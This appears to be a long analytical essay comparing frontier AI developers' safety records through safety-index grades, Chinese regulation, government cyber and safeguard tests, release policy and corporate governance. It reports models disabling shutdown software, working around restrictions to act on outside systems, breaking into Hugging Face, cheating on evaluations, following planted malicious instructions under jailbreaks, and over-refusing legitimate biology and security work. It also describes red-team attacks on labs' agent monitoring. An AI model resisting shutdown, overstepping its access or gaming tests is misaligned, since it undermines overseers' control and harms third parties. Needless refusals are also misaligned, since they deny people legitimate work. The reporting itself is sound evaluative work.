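A policy can also change after reviewers grade it. The 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company released a substantially different version, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Reviewers for the Index criticised the new version for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause.

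### What the grades measure

Both sets of grades rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the institute couldn't assess this, which is a serious omission for anyone choosing a developer to lead.

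The five companies that answered the institute's survey also received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives reviewers more evidence and is itself an indicator, so a secretive company could score lower than an open one with the same practices.

The top four companies stay in the same order even if we leave out the whole information-sharing domain. Tiny differences in score, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba, are meaningless. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and because their individual grades are secret, outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

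Written promises are a weak guide to behaviour. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them. The Index's reviewers try to allow for this. They marked Meta down on governance, for instance, because it enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company, even though it has a reasonable whistleblowing policy. They also found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match what the companies did, and concluded that these companies' stated commitments were an unreliable sign of practice. That conclusion is sensible, but it also casts doubt on the many indicators that reward stated commitments.

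The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for limits on AI. One of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Some reviewers also have strong public views. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the institute quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal calling companies' lack of progress "scandalous". The panel also includes Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing.

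Reviewers who think the whole industry is reckless will presumably give every company low grades without changing the ranking, but a bias towards companies that talk about catastrophe would change it. There is some risk of this because another indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Anthropic's leaders do so constantly, while Mistral's play them down. The indicator is useful if leaders who worry in public also take more precautions in private, but it overrates their companies if they mostly talk.

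Mistral, which ranked last, objected on other grounds, telling AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes model weights, and companies score higher on one indicator if they stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download it. On that point, Mistral is describing a real danger of open-weight models more than a flaw in the Index. A company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Mistral has neither, though it promised a framework at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

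A grade for good practices doesn't estimate risk, which also depends on how powerful a company's models are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A company with an F and a mediocre model may be less dangerous than one with a C+ that is close to building AI that improves itself. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, as racing towards self-improving AI. The institute also lists concentration of power among the harms that its current-harms domain doesn't capture, so someone who mainly fears that a safe company could become too powerful will learn little from that company's score.

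The evidence is already somewhat old. It predates both OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July and the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators. Those evaluators could eventually observe what companies do when they aren't writing for the public, which neither grading covers.

For now, the grades are good enough to distinguish Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from xAI, but not to justify favouring Anthropic over OpenAI. In the subsidy model, helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often made a disaster more likely. Anthropic looks only somewhat more safety-conscious than OpenAI, which it leads by 0.38 points in one grading and one percentage point in the other.

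### The rules Chinese companies work under

None of the Chinese companies in the Index has published a safety framework, so Stelling and colleagues could not include any of them. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments made there. But the Chinese government writes many of the rules that American companies write for themselves. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of this regulatory system and let them decide how much credit it deserved.

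The strongest rules are national laws and regulations. China, for example, has had rules for generative AI services since 2023. Depending on the service, a company may have to register its algorithms, pass a security assessment before release, label AI-generated content, record the sources of its training data and make its models refuse certain requests. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend its service or revoke its licence. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework.

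Technical standards rank below the laws and are voluntary in name, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI and took effect that November. Companies use it for their security assessments, so in practice they can hardly ignore it. Draft rules and policy documents carry no penalties, but companies often follow them early to stay on good terms with the government. Local governments mainly offer rewards, such as subsidies and vouchers for computing power, which they can withdraw.

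These rules may help explain why Chinese companies do best on current harms and worst on risk assessment. The state requires them to control what their models say to the public. As of the July Index, no binding national rule or standard explicitly covered frontier risks or how to assess them, so a company could obey every rule without checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

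"Safety" in these rules also includes political control. Chinese regulators don't want models to produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political criticism. A model that refuses to discuss such criticism may do well in a Chinese assessment while helping somewhat to concentrate power.

### Framework 3.0

China's government has been paying more attention to frontier risks. On 14 September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released a new version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had described the 2025 version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

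TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inside the technology, those from its use and those from its wider effects on society. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict or control. The risks it lists inside the technology include models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. Much of this resembles the content of American safety frameworks.

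TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", although it also wants development and security to have equal weight. It counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. It criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. It also criticises open models, which include most of China's leading ones, because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't repair every copy.

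The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. It could therefore become binding in practice, as earlier standards did, but we can't tell from its release alone what DeepSeek or Alibaba will do differently.

In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The government has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and hasn't proposed embedded evaluators.

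### "Complete passivity"

The reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. That criticism was mostly fair on the evidence available in June. The government had not yet told companies how to assess frontier risks, so a company that waited for instructions had little reason to assess them. All three companies got an F for risk assessment.

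The charge fits DeepSeek better than Z.ai or Alibaba. Reviewers credited Z.ai with doing some safety research and taking precautions with models it uses internally, and praised Alibaba for being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They listed no such progress at DeepSeek. All three face the same national rules, so the rules can't explain these differences.

The Future of Life Institute itself says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. Four of the American companies have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. American policies also aren't purely voluntary, because California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Part of the American advantage on paper may therefore come from Californian law rather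 than greater concern for safety.

A mandatory Chinese standard for agents would make it easier to judge the reviewers' criticism that companies are passive about safety. If the standard includes demanding tests and regulators enforce it, even a company that does only what the government requires will have to do real work to prevent loss of control. The criticism will still apply if the standard mostly covers content and paperwork.

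## What tests of the models show about their developers

Testers can run a model to measure how much harm it can do, how readily it helps people who ask for something harmful, and how often it breaks rules on its own. A written policy doesn't reveal these things. A developer's models may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and the results so far don't divide neatly by country.

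### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one part of the test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and they earned credit for partial progress. Kimi scored 32%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

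The other part simulated a company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. The attack had 32 steps, and Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

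Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. This test can't show that American models are better guarded, because the institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards (such as filters that block dangerous requests) to measure their full ability. The result is evidence that Kimi was less capable and that its own safeguards were weak. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is rough, since it rests on the 41 flaws alone.

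### How readily the models help

CAISI compared safeguards more directly in September 2025, when it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. It found that when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulation.

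By the following summer the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. But when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks, without saying the purpose was malicious, it never refused.

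The wording of the tasks may explain why SaferAI got a harsher result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A safeguard that works only when people admit to bad intentions won't hinder many criminals. But Claude's refusals can also block legitimate work, since security staff need help with some of the same tasks.

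In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, unlike in the Kimi test, CAISI ran the American models with the protections that the public gets. But it ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. That is the right comparison for someone worried about attackers who download a model, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai treats its own customers.

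Chinese models also differ a lot from one another. The security company F5 publishes an index of how well models resist manipulation. In July 2026, it gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models 81 and GLM-5.2 47, while Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93. F5 sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about manipulation, but that doesn't explain why one Chinese model scored so much higher than another.

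### Governments as testers

Part of CAISI's job is to help secure American leadership in AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, CAISI quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's measurements show the gap between the United States and China widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

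We can partly check CAISI against the British institute. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both that model and GLM-5.2. Each estimate below is the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the earlier American model it roughly matched:

| Tester | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
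|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek itself | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose to report | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 |

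Both governments found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's. They are allies and work together, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation, but nothing here suggests that CAISI distorted its scores. DeepSeek's own figure is the outlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its figure more believable than one based on benchmarks the developer selected.

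The choice of American models is a bigger problem. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 used American models only from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades for their safety practices. A comparison between GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok might give quite different results.

### Breaking rules without being asked

The Beijing group Fangcun AI tested the October 2026 release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for behaviour users had not asked for. The group ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public service and took no money from the company. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite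 instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including one about blackmail. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

The leading American models misbehave as well. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued one during AISI's testing, in an incident where agents acted against real people and organisations. Nobody has run the same set of tests on DeepSeek's models and these American ones, so we can't rank them, but the problem isn't confined to one country's developers.

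Governments may be paying too little attention to what models do. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, complained that the US and Chinese governments were arguing over whose models people should use when the more important news was what a model had done.

The Chinese record is harder to examine. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville read Chinese developers' technical papers and found reports of agents exploiting the network access they had and sometimes crashing internal systems. The papers describe the same underlying fault as in the Hugging Face incident, which is that training rewards a model for high scores even if it gets them in ways nobody intended. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or into another company's systems.

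A lack of published safety results is weak evidence about how safe a developer's models are. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It gave no comparable American figure. Chinese institutions do test domestic models. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated 15 in July 2025 and put nine in its medium-risk category. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so customers can't use those results to pick the safer developer.

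### Refusals and censorship

A high refusal rate can reflect caution or censorship. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, found that Chinese models scored 94.7–99.7% on refusing harmful requests and American models 39.5–50.4%. Some of the requests concerned region-specific harms, so the gap may partly reflect local rules about content. When the testers tried to trick the models, GPT-5.4 resisted every time and Claude 90.2% of the time, while several Chinese models resisted between 40% and 70% of the time. From these results, a government that wants classroom software that refuses harmful requests and one that fears skilled attackers could reasonably choose different models.

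Political censorship is easier to attribute to the developer's country. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Pan and Xu, cited in *PowerBench* (2026), found that models from China refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. The 22 models tested in *PowerBench* refused requests that didn't concern Chinese politics about as often in Chinese as in the average language. The extra refusals in Chinese therefore seem to depend more on the subject than on the language.

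### The most dangerous models are closed

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model still solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

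Given only a goal and no human help, the models did original security research to reach it. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Kimi K3 had finished the older, weakly defended network only once in ten tries.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test too, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Unusually, the network had no cloud services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the centre thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company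 networks unaided.

So the developer with weaker safeguards doesn't necessarily have the more dangerous model. Testers could attempt whatever they wanted with Kimi K3, but it wasn't capable enough to do the worst damage. The Astra models are capable enough, so OpenAI's safeguards matter a great deal. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability.

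These protections help, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that skilled attackers still bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Refusing bad customers also doesn't stop a model from attacking someone without being asked, as OpenAI's models did in July.

### Country or release policy?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the countries often means comparing release policies. Testing only open-weight models avoids much of this problem. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight models from the United States, China and France with attacks meant to draw out harmful answers in European languages. The attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. They succeeded more often against Meta's Llama models,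 which are also American, and most often against Mistral Nemo, which is French. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, they succeeded more often against the smaller one than the larger.

Some of these models are old (the Mistral one dates from July 2024), so they are a poor guide to what each company does now. But *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral models on 2,693 prompts and again found that the Mistral model refused least in English. Both studies' results are consistent with the AI Safety Index, where Mistral came last. Among open-weight models, the developer seems to matter more than the country.

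Refusal training matters less once anyone can download the model. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often undo it easily, and CAISI treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse. OpenAI's careful training of gpt-oss protects ordinary users who leave the model as it is, but may do little to stop a determined attacker. The risk of deliberate misuse therefore depends more on whether a developer publishes the weights than on who the developer is or which country it is in.

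Developers could also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to unlock. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

### Publishing a model permanently

The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence. If OpenAI finds a weakness in Astra's safeguards, it can fix the weakness, ban the people exploiting it or withdraw the model. Moonshot can do these things only on its own service, and copies of Kimi K3 elsewhere will keep any weaknesses they have.

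Open-weight models can also be very cheap to misuse. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt to attack its older simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which partly makes up for DeepSeek being worse at the attack.

Releasing a model's weights also has benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their needs and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or discontinue it. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety work requires. For people worried about power concentration, the main benefit is that no company or government can switch off everyone's copies.

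But a developer that gives up control of its model may gain influence in other ways. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, people had built over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) thought the spread of Chinese open-weight models could change whose technology other countries rely on.

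It is less clear what China can do with this influence. American officials worry that Chinese models will spread Beijing's political views, but models built from them don't always repeat those views. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the new model's answer acknowledged evidence of the detention of Uyghurs, where a DeepSeek model's answer had denied that any existed. This is one experiment by a company that sells customised models, and it doesn't help people who use DeepSeek unchanged. Officials also fear hidden backdoors that could steal users' information, but nobody has produced solid evidence of any.

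Publishing a model too early is also a harder mistake to correct than keeping it closed for too long, because a company can't take back a model it has published. This is a good reason to delay publishing the most capable models, but not to keep them closed forever, since the dangers of concentrated control may grow the longer only a few companies have them.

A delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems. AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models in hacking ability shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, based on similar figures, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

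## How safety-minded developers have behaved under competition

Grades and tests describe a developer as it is now, but anyone who backs it is betting on how it will behave later, when it has more money and more to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases so far. Both were founded to build AI more safely than others would, and both are now among the most valuable companies in the world. Two companies are a very small sample, and nobody can know how they would have behaved without competing with each other, but their record is still better evidence than their founders' intentions.

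### Two companies founded on safety

OpenAI's original directors had no duty to increase profits. Altman had helped design this structure so that the company could build powerful AI without commercial pressure to cut corners. In November 2023 the directors used their independence to dismiss him. He returned five days later after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

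The investors and employees who reversed the decision had no votes on the board, but OpenAI could hardly function without them. Formal control over a company gives a board much less power if investors and employees can threaten to leave.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported that the founders wanted a company that put safety first, but also believed that leading on safety meant building the most advanced models. Competing at the frontier was therefore part of their plan from the start, rather than something investors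 later forced on the company.

When Altman returned, Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it couldn't. Anthropic has an independent trust that elects directors, but a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. That was reassuring for customers who feared chaos, but it also meant the trust had less power over management than OpenAI's directors had just tried to use.

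### Who can overrule management

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, but different people choose their directors:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change | Reorganisation in October 2025 | Stock market listing on 19 November 2026 |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses three, other shareholders choose three, and the trust and a board committee must agree on the seventh |
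| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board |
| Has anyone tried? | Yes, in 2023, and the board lost | No |

OpenAI's old board could ignore profit, but since the company's reorganisation the directors of its business have had to weigh it against the public benefit.

Anthropic's trust could end up one vote short if it wanted to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, against the founders' wishes. It can elect and remove three of the seven directors by itself. It also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders will probably control this committee. According to KSL, one of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

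The founders kept their narrow majority of the votes on general matters after the listing, so control did not pass to public investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

But financial interests can influence a company even without voting power, as OpenAI found in 2023. Each Anthropic founder holds more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Anthropic also has some $500 billion of compute deals. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the deals equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Revenue is growing fast and the company presumably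 won't have to pay all at once, but these obligations make it hard to stop selling better models.

The law doesn't settle how much profit directors should give up. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the structure is meant to prevent a case like Twitter's, where directors in effect had to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and have never faced such a choice.

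### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the necessary protections. Keeping that promise might have required it to stop while its competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, as Exame describes it, the company will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, get outside reviews in some circumstances, and at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

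Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the company had reversed course.

The argument is reasonable, and Fudenberg and Koh's model also has the leader pausing while the follower races. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Either the promise was a mistake from the start or the company became less willing to make the sacrifices it required.

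The new conditions are also much easier to meet without slowing down. The lead changes every few months, so Anthropic will often be in second place, where the condition doesn't apply. When it leads, its own management judges the risk. And if every company promised only to match its competitors' safety efforts, none would have to improve.

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. The blog doesn't claim that one caused the other. Competition intensified over the same period, so we can't tell from the dates whether wealth or rivalry mattered more. The dates are consistent with the worry that a small company may not keep its promises once it succeeds.

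Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic held out longer than OpenAI, then gave much the same reason for retreating.

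### What the companies gave up

Anthropic's restraint probably set it back most when it delayed the public release of its Mythos model. *AI #163*, by thezvi, reported in April 2026 that Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Amodei says the company had models of this class in February but released none to the public until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Until then it offered Mythos to a limited group of partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. He thinks Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay.

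Anthropic could afford this, as its annual recurring revenue had risen from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by early April. But it still gave up sales, and many organisations got time to repair their systems.

Amodei says Anthropic's biology safeguards have also driven away customers. In a long public reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, he says the safeguards block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The newsletter's summary of the costly decisions he listed does not include a pause in training.

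A developer can keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's delay slowed the spread of a dangerous ability, which is valuable, but it didn't necessarily slow the company's research.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

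OpenAI has a weaker reputation for caution than Anthropic, but it sacrificed development speed more directly. Its September pause lasted only eleven days and followed a containment failure. It shows that a company will stop briefly after something has gone wrong, which is much easier than stopping for months to prevent a possible problem. OpenAI also mentioned the pause when reporters asked what it stood to gain from its warnings about AI, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to sell shares, so a reputation for caution was worth money to them.

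### Incidents at both companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have acted on other people's systems despite the care both companies took. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

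The Hugging Face break-in looks more serious because the models got into another company's systems. But in each incident, the company gave capable agents a goal, failed to contain them properly and cut off their internet access afterwards.

Independent testers found similar weaknesses in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their AI agents. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which it conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both tests revealed several new vulnerabilities. The published summaries don't show whose were worse, and both companies deserve some credit for letting outsiders test their monitoring.

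Anthropic was less candid with Congress. In a letter that it later walked back, it said that Claude's attacks on outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real website, but not why the model ignored a restriction once it was there.

### Criticism from staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood this well but were racing to be first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

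TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that two senior Anthropic employees largely agreed with a former colleague about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals were less responsible.

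These are personal opinions, but they come from people with inside knowledge of the companies. If they are right, employees' fear of AI doesn't slow a company down much. It may even speed the company up, because the more dangerous the technology seems, the more important it is that somebody careful builds it first.

OpenAI has lost safety staff too. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has the stronger safety culture but sees signs that it is weakening, as some staff assume the company will manage because it is better run than its rivals. This is one observer's impression from conversations, though we would expect such weakening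 in a company that has grown so fast.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published what it called the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the text, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first despite warning that the technology could concentrate power and escape human control. The statement also accuses the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

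By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including Tegmark, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and some people who want AI to develop faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed too, although the models that had broken into his company were OpenAI's.

The researcher Nathan Lambert, who has also criticized Anthropic, thought the statement's wording was too strong. Exame points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

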